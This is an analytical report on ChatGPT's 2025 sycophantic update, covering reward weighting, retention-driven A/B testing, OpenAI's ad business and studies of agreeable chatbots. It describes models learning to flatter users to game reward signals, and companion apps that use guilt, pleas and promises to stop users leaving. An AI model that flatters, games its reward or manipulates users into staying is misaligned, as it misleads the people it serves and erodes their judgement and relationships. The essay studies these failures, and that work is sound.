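OpenAI's explanation of the update's sycophancy concerns the mix of rewards used in reinforcement learning. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI does not say what that signal measured.

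An invented example shows how an added signal can have this effect. A user asks ChatGPT to comment on a weak short story. A candid reply, which explains why the ending doesn't work, scores 0.70 on the primary reward and 0.50 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.60 and 0.80. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal has a weight of w, the totals are

candid reply = 0.70 + 0.50w

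flattering reply = 0.60 + 0.80w

The flattering reply scores 0.10 lower on the primary reward and 0.30 higher on thumbs, so it gets the higher total reward when w is greater than 0.10/0.30, or one third. If the company scaled the two weights to add up to 1, the threshold would be a thumbs weight of one quarter. The last column of the table uses the formula from Shapira and colleagues' analysis and assumes that the original model writes each reply half the time and that the penalty for moving away from that model has weight β = 0.05.

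| Thumbs weight w | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 73% |

The primary reward has the same weight and scores in every row, so its influence falls only because the thumbs signal now counts too. At a thumbs weight of 0.2, the candid reply still has the higher total, but the share of flattering replies has already risen from 12% to 31%.

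An outsider could not tell from the weights alone which signal had more influence. A signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the difference between the replies' scores on that signal. If the thumbs scores were 0.50 and 0.56 instead of 0.50 and 0.80, the flattering reply would win only with a thumbs weight above 1.67. Conversely, an engineer who adds a signal with a modest weight can change the model a great deal if that signal's scores vary widely.

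A similar calculation shows how several changes can pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose the candid reply leads the flattering one by 0.10, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.04. The candid reply still leads by 0.06 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.02 after all three. Separate tests would have revealed this only if someone had measured how much each change reduced the lead.

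Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. In his view, reinforcement learning with several rewards always improves the one that is easiest to raise. That is an overstatement, because the result also depends on how the rewards are weighted. But flattery is probably easier to learn than accuracy, since a model can compliment almost any message without the knowledge it would need to answer a question about, for example, inheritance tax.

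### Whether to reward users' clicks at all

OpenAI defended the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This argument is more convincing for a program that crashes or a recipe missing an ingredient than for personal advice, where a user may click thumbs-down on a reply because it is right. Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, since nobody understood all the ways it could fail.

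Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, wanted companies to stop using user feedback as a training reward altogether. In an argument quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he said that reinforcement learning tends to find shortcuts to a high score. A shortcut on mathematics problems does limited harm because it produces answers that only look correct, but when the score comes from users, the shortcut is to influence them. Williams and colleagues had observed models influencing simulated users, including some who were only a small minority.

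Shear's proposal would remove one source of flattery, but a company that ignored its users' ratings would lose some information that only users have, such as whether the advice about a leaking tap stopped the leak. It would also depend more on paid raters, who sometimes favour flattery too. As a compromise, the company could use the ratings to find failures but leave the ratings out of the reward. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not promise to do this in its post-mortem. OpenAI said that it would revise how it uses feedback and give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

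### The A/B test as an optimizer

A company is optimizing for return visits if it builds several versions of a chatbot, releases the one that users return to most, and builds the next versions from it. This is true even if no formula in its training code includes return visits. Breeders changed dogs in much the same way, by choosing which ones had puppies, without knowing any genetics.

A test can favor changes that the engineers didn't intend, because an update to a language model usually alters more than its target. A change meant to improve coding may also make the model warmer, more talkative or less willing to admit that it doesn't know something. If one of these side effects brings people back, the version that has it is more likely to win the test. Real improvements also bring people back, so the return rate doesn't show whether people returned because the model got better or because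 it ends each answer with a tempting question.

This kind of selection is weak, however. Deciding whether to release a version supplies only one bit of information, and choosing one of four candidates supplies two. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can score a very large number of replies and adjust the parameters after each batch. A release decision also cannot create behaviour that none of the candidates shows.

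Suppose the candidates' effects on return follow a normal distribution and the company always keeps the better of two. The winner will average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If sycophancy has a correlation of 0.3 with return, each choice raises sycophancy by about 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.17 standard deviations. Five such updates would raise it by 0.85 if the new candidates always varied as much as the old ones and the tests measured return perfectly. Real tests are noisier, so the drift would be slower, and it would be hard to notice because no single update would change much.

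The A/B test that gated HH's release probably mattered more for the behaviour it let through than for any it created. OpenAI's test counted thumbs-up ratings, and a model rewarded for those ratings is likely to do well on such a test whether or not its advice is any better.

The Model Behavior team's vibe check was more independent, because its members had not supplied the clicks. They judged the model by what OpenAI had said it should be like. Mowshowitz would have given these testers a veto, so managers who wanted to launch would have had to persuade them first. OpenAI did not go quite that far, but it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

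Lambert thought ChatGPT's flattery came from an error in training and evaluation. He disagreed with people who believed that OpenAI had intended it and retreated only because of the reaction. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies, and wrote that increasing retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is useful evidence about the trainers' intentions, but not about how companies choose which version to release. The trainers may be thinking about refusals and coding while somebody else compares how often users return and chooses the version on that basis. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's product team did watch those return rates.

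### What the case can prove

User approval contributed to the release of a sycophantic model, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model sycophantic. OpenAI says it launched the model, HH, because the users who tried it responded well, despite its testers' doubts. This account is more credible because OpenAI had good reason to play down the decision.

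It is less certain that *retention* contributed. In its two posts, OpenAI said that the A/B tests looked at patterns of use, but not how many people came back. The claim that HH's users were more likely to return daily comes from four unnamed employees. Their agreement makes it more credible, but nobody has published the size of the difference, the margin of error or the length of the test. Their description would fit a rise from 40.0% to 40.2% as well as a rise from 40% to 45%.

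The test also compared whole versions. HH had changes besides its tone, including improvements to memory and problem-solving, and any of these could have brought people back. To show that flattery was the reason, the test would have had to compare two versions that differed only in sycophancy.

OpenAI called its account of the training an "early assessment" and wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They do not say how the teams reached this conclusion.

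Researchers usually test the effect of one change with an *ablation*, in which they leave it out, train again and compare the results. The three changes that OpenAI named can be combined in eight ways, from none to all three. Measuring sycophancy in each would show whether the thumbs signal was enough by itself to increase it, or mattered only together with the others. OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

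Factors other than the reward also contributed. The original system prompt told the model to adapt to the user, and replacing it helped. But OpenAI still withdrew the model, and the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin doubted that the company could easily correct such behaviour through prompts. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This is consistent with later experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which a user profile increased inappropriate agreement. Without an ablation, it is impossible to say how much of HH's behaviour came from the clicks.

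The public reaction also does not show that most users disliked HH, because people who post about a chatbot on X are a small and unusual group. They also see each other's screenshots, so they can easily spot a pattern of flattery where a single user might see only a friendly remark. Lambert suggested that HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly when people wanted to reflect on their lives or debate something. If so, the A/B test would have measured a real average improvement but missed the conversations in which flattery did the most harm.

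In its shorter post, OpenAI suggests another explanation, that it focused on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If flattery worked like clickbait, users would eventually learn that ChatGPT praised everything, and some would stop coming back. But users might want flattery, as some readers want cruel jokes about a rival party, and keep coming back for it. OpenAI withdrew HH too soon to tell, and it has published no return rates for the days HH was in use.

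More evidence may come from legal proceedings. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If released, the results of the A/B test that HH won would show how much more often its users returned and how long OpenAI had tracked them.

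## Return rates and revenue at the chatbot companies, August 2025 to late 2026

On 4 August 2025, three months after withdrawing its flattering April update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company writes that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

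A company can shorten sessions and still want more daily use, because a third hour of conversation doesn't increase its count of daily active users (DAU). On the same day as the post, OpenAI introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. The reminder shown in the post has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which lets users say that they wasted their time.

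### When return shows benefit

OpenAI infers that ChatGPT is useful from the fact that people return to it, which is reasonable when they can check the results. If someone asks ChatGPT to convert recipes from ounces to grams and their cakes keep collapsing, they will probably stop asking. The inference is weaker when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or when something other than usefulness brings them back.

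Suppose three people open ChatGPT every day for three months. A nurse practises Spanish and can now speak it with some of her patients. A man opens the app in every supermarket queue and can't remember what he asked. A woman asks it how to answer each message from her sister and no longer trusts herself to reply alone. All three have perfect retention, so to tell them apart, a company would have to find out whether the nurse's Spanish has improved, whether the man thinks the time was well spent, and whether the woman could still manage without help.

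Return rates can also miss a benefit to the user. The nurse may become fluent and stop practising, and someone who only needs help with their annual taxes will be absent for most of the year.

In March 2026 an interviewer for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, to divide 100 points among the product's metrics. Turley put them all on long-term retention. He said that if enough people come back after three months, ChatGPT must be solving their problems. He also said that the true measure of success is whether ChatGPT helps people achieve their goals, but that these goals differ widely, from getting healthy to doing taxes. Retention is thus a proxy for how well ChatGPT helps people achieve their goals, which has no common unit. Three months is long enough for novelty to wear off and for many disappointed users to leave, but habits and dependence can easily last that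 long too.

Turley said that when ChatGPT was mainly a work product, people used it less at weekends and in summer. Web search and personalization then changed how people came back, and most use is now on phones. Steady weekend use could mean that people have a purpose, such as planning dinner, or that they open the app without thinking.

When a notification prompts someone to return to a chatbot, the visit is also weaker evidence that they found the last one useful. OpenAI's Pulse feature sends people information they haven't requested, which Turley described as the model prompting the user. Facebook's notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which suggests that a company should wait a long time before judging such a feature.

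The most direct evidence against treating heavy use as a good sign comes from a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, and some may be better off than they would have been without it, but heavy use still did not indicate that someone was doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours every day while it confirmed their delusions.

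OpenAI has some of the information needed for a better test. Turley said that automatic classifiers sort conversations by use, so his team can see which uses an update has improved. The company could compare how often users return after coding help and after conversations about loneliness, and later ask both groups whether ChatGPT had helped. It would learn much more from this than from a single retention rate for all users.

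### The protest over GPT-4o and the goal of 5% more daily users

Days after the August post, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Users filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people had lost workflows that relied on an older model, while others felt bereft. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and that its warmth had felt human.

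Three days after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers. This gave users who missed its warmth a reason to pay.

The protest shows how strongly some people felt about GPT-4o, but not that the model was good for them, since people also miss harmful things such as cigarettes. The protesters' accounts of their lives are better evidence of benefit than their wish to have the model back. People who had been harmed, or who didn't notice the change, had less reason to post.

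In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the message told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

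Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot each week, for an average of 3.5 days each, which gives 500 daily users. To reach 525, the company could attract 50 more people with the same habits or get the existing 1,000 to come on about 3.7 days a week. Someone who asks seven questions on Sunday adds a seventh as much to the daily average as someone who asks one every day. More frequent visits therefore help the company meet its goal, whether or not they are long or useful.

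Daily use is also a poor measure of how the people most at risk are affected. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These groups are too small for OpenAI to reach a 5% goal by keeping them attached. But if an update doubled their number, daily use might hardly change, so the company would need a separate measure to notice.

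Turley's message fits the idea that flattery brings people back, since the less flattering model was apparently less popular. But rivals were also improving, and some users disliked GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to its tone.

OpenAI responded partly by letting people choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The setting records the tone people say they want, so the company doesn't have to guess it from clicks. But someone who chooses "friendly" doesn't necessarily want a friendly answer that is wrong. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and he promised erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI was still working on an adult version in January 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*.

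Altman raised the alert level to "code red" in early December. In a memo, he called for better personalization, speed and reliability, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the 5% goal. In January, its chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that daily and weekly users were still reaching record highs, but gave no numbers. The company missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Cancelled subscriptions also remained a problem.

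OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That base looks low, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions. With 400 million daily users, the figure would be 400,000. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because most users could not select it. If 5% of users had paid for access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

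Some of these users sent thousands of messages to a live podcast with Altman, and others tried to build their own versions through the API, where GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI was evidently willing to lose some of its most attached users, though it had kept part of what they liked. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that this feedback influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

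On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. No court has established the allegations, as Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes.

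### What a long conversation costs or earns

Every answer costs the company some computing. Whether a longer conversation is worth this cost depends on who pays. For one user in one month, a simple formula is

profit = S + m · (a − c)

Here S is the subscription fee, m is the number of answers, a is the average advertising income per answer, and c is the computing cost per answer.

OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a click earns $4, one answer in ten carries an ad, and one viewer in 200 clicks on it. Then a = 0.1 × 0.005 × $4 = $0.002. If an answer costs $0.001 to compute, the monthly results are:

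| Plan | 200 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free, without ads | −$0.20 | −$2.00 |
| Free, with ads | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| $8 a month, with ads | $8.20 | $10.00 |
| $20 a month, without ads | $19.80 | $18.00 |

Each additional answer costs the company a tenth of a cent without ads and earns it a tenth of a cent with them. One of OpenAI's offers follows the same logic. When its advertising test began, OpenAI said that free users could turn off ads if they accepted fewer messages a day.

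A subscription nevertheless gives the company a strong reason to encourage frequent use. If a subscriber renews each month with probability s, the subscription lasts 1/(1 − s) months on average. At a renewal rate of 90%, it lasts ten months, and the light user on the $20 plan brings in 10 × $19.80 = $198. The heavy user brings in only $18 a month, but is worth as much at a renewal rate of 90.9%. The company therefore recovers the cost of ten times as much use if that use raises the renewal rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

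Friar makes this connection in general terms, writing that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", people use them more deeply and persistently, and that this predictability strengthens OpenAI's economics. She doesn't mention ads in that passage, and a dependable habit is valuable under either business model.

A model that reasons at length before replying might cost $0.02 per answer instead of $0.001. At 2,000 answers a month, the $20 subscriber would then cost $40 to serve, and every renewal would add to the loss. Turley compared unlimited plans to unlimited electricity and expects prices to change. If OpenAI charged by use, it would earn more from longer work, as a lawyer paid by the hour does, and would again have a reason to prolong it.

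Conversations don't all earn the same advertising revenue either. OpenAI said its ad test would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Under that rule, another hour of conversation about loneliness adds costs but no ad revenue, while two messages about running shoes may earn some. Advertisers who pay per click also pay no more for a click at the end of a long conversation than for one at the start. Still, people who return every evening to talk about their worries will sometimes ask about shoes, so retaining them has commercial value even if most of their conversations earn nothing from ads.

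### Ads in ChatGPT

Friar once said that OpenAI had "no active plans to pursue advertising", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. By December 2025 the company had advertising plans, which that month's code red memo delayed, Fortune (2025) reported. About six weeks later OpenAI announced a US test of ads, which began in February. By 31 August 2026 the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

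Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month in the United States when it launched there, but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. Most ChatGPT users are on the plans with ads, according to StartupCafe's *ChatGPT, jucător pe piața de publicitate online*, a Romanian report based on CNBC. With about a billion weekly users in August, ad revenue of $1 billion a year comes to only about a dollar per user. It is also less than 5% of the annual revenue rate of more than $20 billion that Friar gives for 2025.

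In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and will be labeled and kept separate from them. The company also promises not to sell conversations to advertisers and to always offer a way to avoid ads. It says that it does not optimize for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

If OpenAI keeps these promises, a shoe company can't pay ChatGPT to praise its shoes. ChatGPT's answers can still affect which ads appear, because the system chooses ads partly from the current conversation. For example, ChatGPT might explain how to treat a blister and then offer to compare walking boots. If the user accepts, the system could show a boot advertisement, even though no advertiser influenced the conversation. If OpenAI chose between model versions partly by how much they earned, its models could come to make more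 such offers. OpenAI doesn't say in the principles whether it considers advertising income when choosing between versions. The principles exclude time spent as a target, but not return visits or the number of messages.

In September, OpenAI also began testing conversational agents sponsored by businesses with selected US advertisers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). A sponsored agent presumably represents the business that pays for it, so the promise about ChatGPT's own answers would protect users only if they can easily tell those answers from the agent's.

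### Google, Anthropic and Meta

In May 2025, Google began selling ads in the United States in AI Mode, the part of its search engine where people can ask follow-up questions. In October 2026 it announced "multiturn ads", which also appear with the answers to follow-up questions. Google will label them "Sponsored", but they can appear "directly within or alongside" the generated answers, according to its statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from answers is stricter on this point. Multiturn ads also change the incentive in the way the formula describes, because a follow-up question, which costs Google money to answer, can now earn money too.

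Google's assurances about personal data have been less durable. In March 2026 it said that people who connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode saw no ads, and that this wasn't changing "right now". It has since started testing ads for them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google says it doesn't base the ads directly on a user's inbox or photos, but it may use summaries and inferences that AI Mode has drawn from them. Google had warned that ads would probably come, so it didn't break a promise. Its March statement, like Friar's remark about having no active plans, described only the present.

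The Gemini app, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, passed one billion monthly users in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't mention advertising in the app or report its number of daily users in its published results. Someone who uses Gemini once in a month counts the same in the monthly total as someone who uses it every day, so the total measures the app's reach but not whether people use it habitually.

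Anthropic has said its chatbot Claude will remain free of ads and should give people space to think. It also used a Super Bowl campaign to mock OpenAI's advertising plans. Without ads, Anthropic earns no advertising income from additional messages, but it still gains when habit leads people to renew their subscriptions.

Meta has been the most direct about engagement. Its engineers openly set out to increase engagement with its AI characters, and their release tests tracked daily use. OpenAI set a goal for the same kind of measure in its Code Orange memo.

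## What people prefer and what does them good: experiments of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Meta judge their chatbots partly by how often people use them. This is a problem for users only if the replies that bring people back differ from those that help them. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams looked for such a difference by giving people chatbots that behaved differently or by following people who used a chatbot for weeks.

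The results are easy to confuse because "what people prefer" can mean several things. Suppose a man has refused to lend his brother money and asks a chatbot whether he was right. He may rate the reply six out of seven (*liking*), send four more messages (*immediate engagement*) and say that he would ask the chatbot again (*intention to return*). Whether he opens the app next week is *measured return*, which companies track as retention. His *welfare* is how his life goes as a result, for example whether he and his brother still talk to each other.

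### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, while the models did so in about 87% on average. The paper reports that the models endorsed users 48% more often, which is a difference in percentage points. According to The Decoder, even the least approving model endorsed the user in 77% of cases.

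These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only about 885 of the 3,027 cases, so it explicitly endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all its replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the unclear replies in other ways.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the poster, and told each model to answer with only a verdict. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. Tossing a coin would have cleared 50%, so the result shows that the models often disagreed with the readers, but not that they were flattering the posters. The tests date from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so current models may have different rates.

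Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a conflict from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a modified version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic version than with the critical one, in points on scales that go up to 7:

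| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
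| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combines three statements: that one should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about oneself. After the live chats, participants who had used the sycophantic version scored about 10% lower on this measure and rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In that message, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic reply.

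The chatbot that people preferred also left them less willing to make up. But the experiments compared agreement with disapproval, and neither is neutral. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say they told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The difference of 0.49 in willingness to make up could mean that agreement lowered it, that criticism raised it, or some of each. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

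The critical version is also unlikely to compete with a commercial chatbot. It told people for eight rounds that they had behaved unacceptably, yet they rated their likelihood of using it again only 0.61 points lower. Many people apparently tolerate criticism fairly well, at least in a paid study.

Willingness to repair a relationship is only a proxy for welfare. For example, a woman who has stopped lending money to a brother who gambles may be right not to apologize. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real quarrels. When a user does owe an apology, much of the harm from not giving it falls on the other person. The user may not notice this harm or have any reason to leave the app.

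Users may also not notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them, whereas readers of clickbait soon find out that they were misled. According to the preprint, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply affected their judgement of the conflict just as much.

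### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

In a later set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made three versions of GPT-4o. They told the first to support the user's views. For the neutral version, they had the model reply without any instruction to take sides, then used a second pass to remove any remaining praise or agreement. The third version challenged the user.

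In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to each of three versions without knowing which was which, then chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the votes, against 33.3% expected by chance. The people who chose it often said it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective. But 45.4% chose one of the other two versions, so releasing the winner to everyone would give nearly half of users a chatbot they liked less.

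The researchers had also asked 228 other people what support they wanted when they needed advice. Those who answered about an AI system rated emotional support and validation as much less important than those who answered about someone close to them. Yet most people in the experiment chose a chatbot whose main attraction was that kind of support. The Twitter audit found a similar gap between stated and revealed preferences for political tweets.

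In the longest experiment, 1,364 people either used one of the three chatbots over three weeks or used none. Chatbot users had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so the results apply to conversations where agreement could do harm, not to chatbot use in general.

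People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Assuming the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

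Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between these two groups in emotional well-being, time spent with other people, or how well participants felt other people understood them. They planned the social satisfaction measure in advance, but only as exploratory, so its result deserves less weight than a main result. Their explanation is that friends seem less satisfying when a chatbot makes people feel almost as well understood as friends do. The statistics are consistent with this, but the researchers did not vary how understood people felt separately from the rest of the chatbot's behaviour.

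Other researchers tested sycophantic chatbots in conversations about politics. PsyPost reports that in three experiments, the last with 1,183 people, the chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and raised their opinion of themselves relative to the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise in self-regard after three weeks of personal advice. The effect may depend on the topic, since agreement may make a person feel well informed in a political argument but not in a conversation about a neglected friendship.

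### When a companion app won't accept a goodbye

In the experiments on advice, the researchers largely set how long people talked. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) instead examines whether a chatbot can prolong a conversation the user is trying to end.

Users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations. The researchers then audited six companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two authors read the chatbots' replies and marked those that used emotional pressure or ignored the goodbye.

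They marked 59% of the answers on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, but none on Flourish. The paper's average of 37% leaves out Flourish; for all six apps, it would be 31%. Chai's low rate is surprising, because in 2023 the company selected replies that users were likely to answer, which should favour such hooks. The audit can't show why the four apps with higher rates had more. A developer might have asked for such replies or rewarded them in training, or the model might have learned them from human conversation, where "Leaving already?" is ordinary politeness.

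To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person got one of six answers and could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

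| Answer to the goodbye | Seconds until leaving | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Promise of "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user owes an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

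All five manipulative answers kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The abstract's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement must refer to the number of messages. It is so large mainly because people who received a plain goodbye hardly ever wrote again. The most effective answer added about 82 seconds.

Enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. In an experiment with another 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 after a 15-minute conversation, while enjoyment was 57 with the promise and 58 without it. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had written again after a manipulative answer. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite about it, and one tried to reassure the chatbot. Engineers who count messages would record all of these replies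 as engagement.

The plea and the grabbed arm made readers significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the promise of "one more thing", which kept people longest, did not. If these ratings predict what users do, a company that wants to retain users has a reason to remove the guilt and threats but not the promise. However, each reader saw only one exchange on a fictional app. People who are intrigued by the promise at first might tire of it with repetition, and a company would have to follow real users for weeks to find out.

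### Heavy use and loneliness

In a longer study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

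On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

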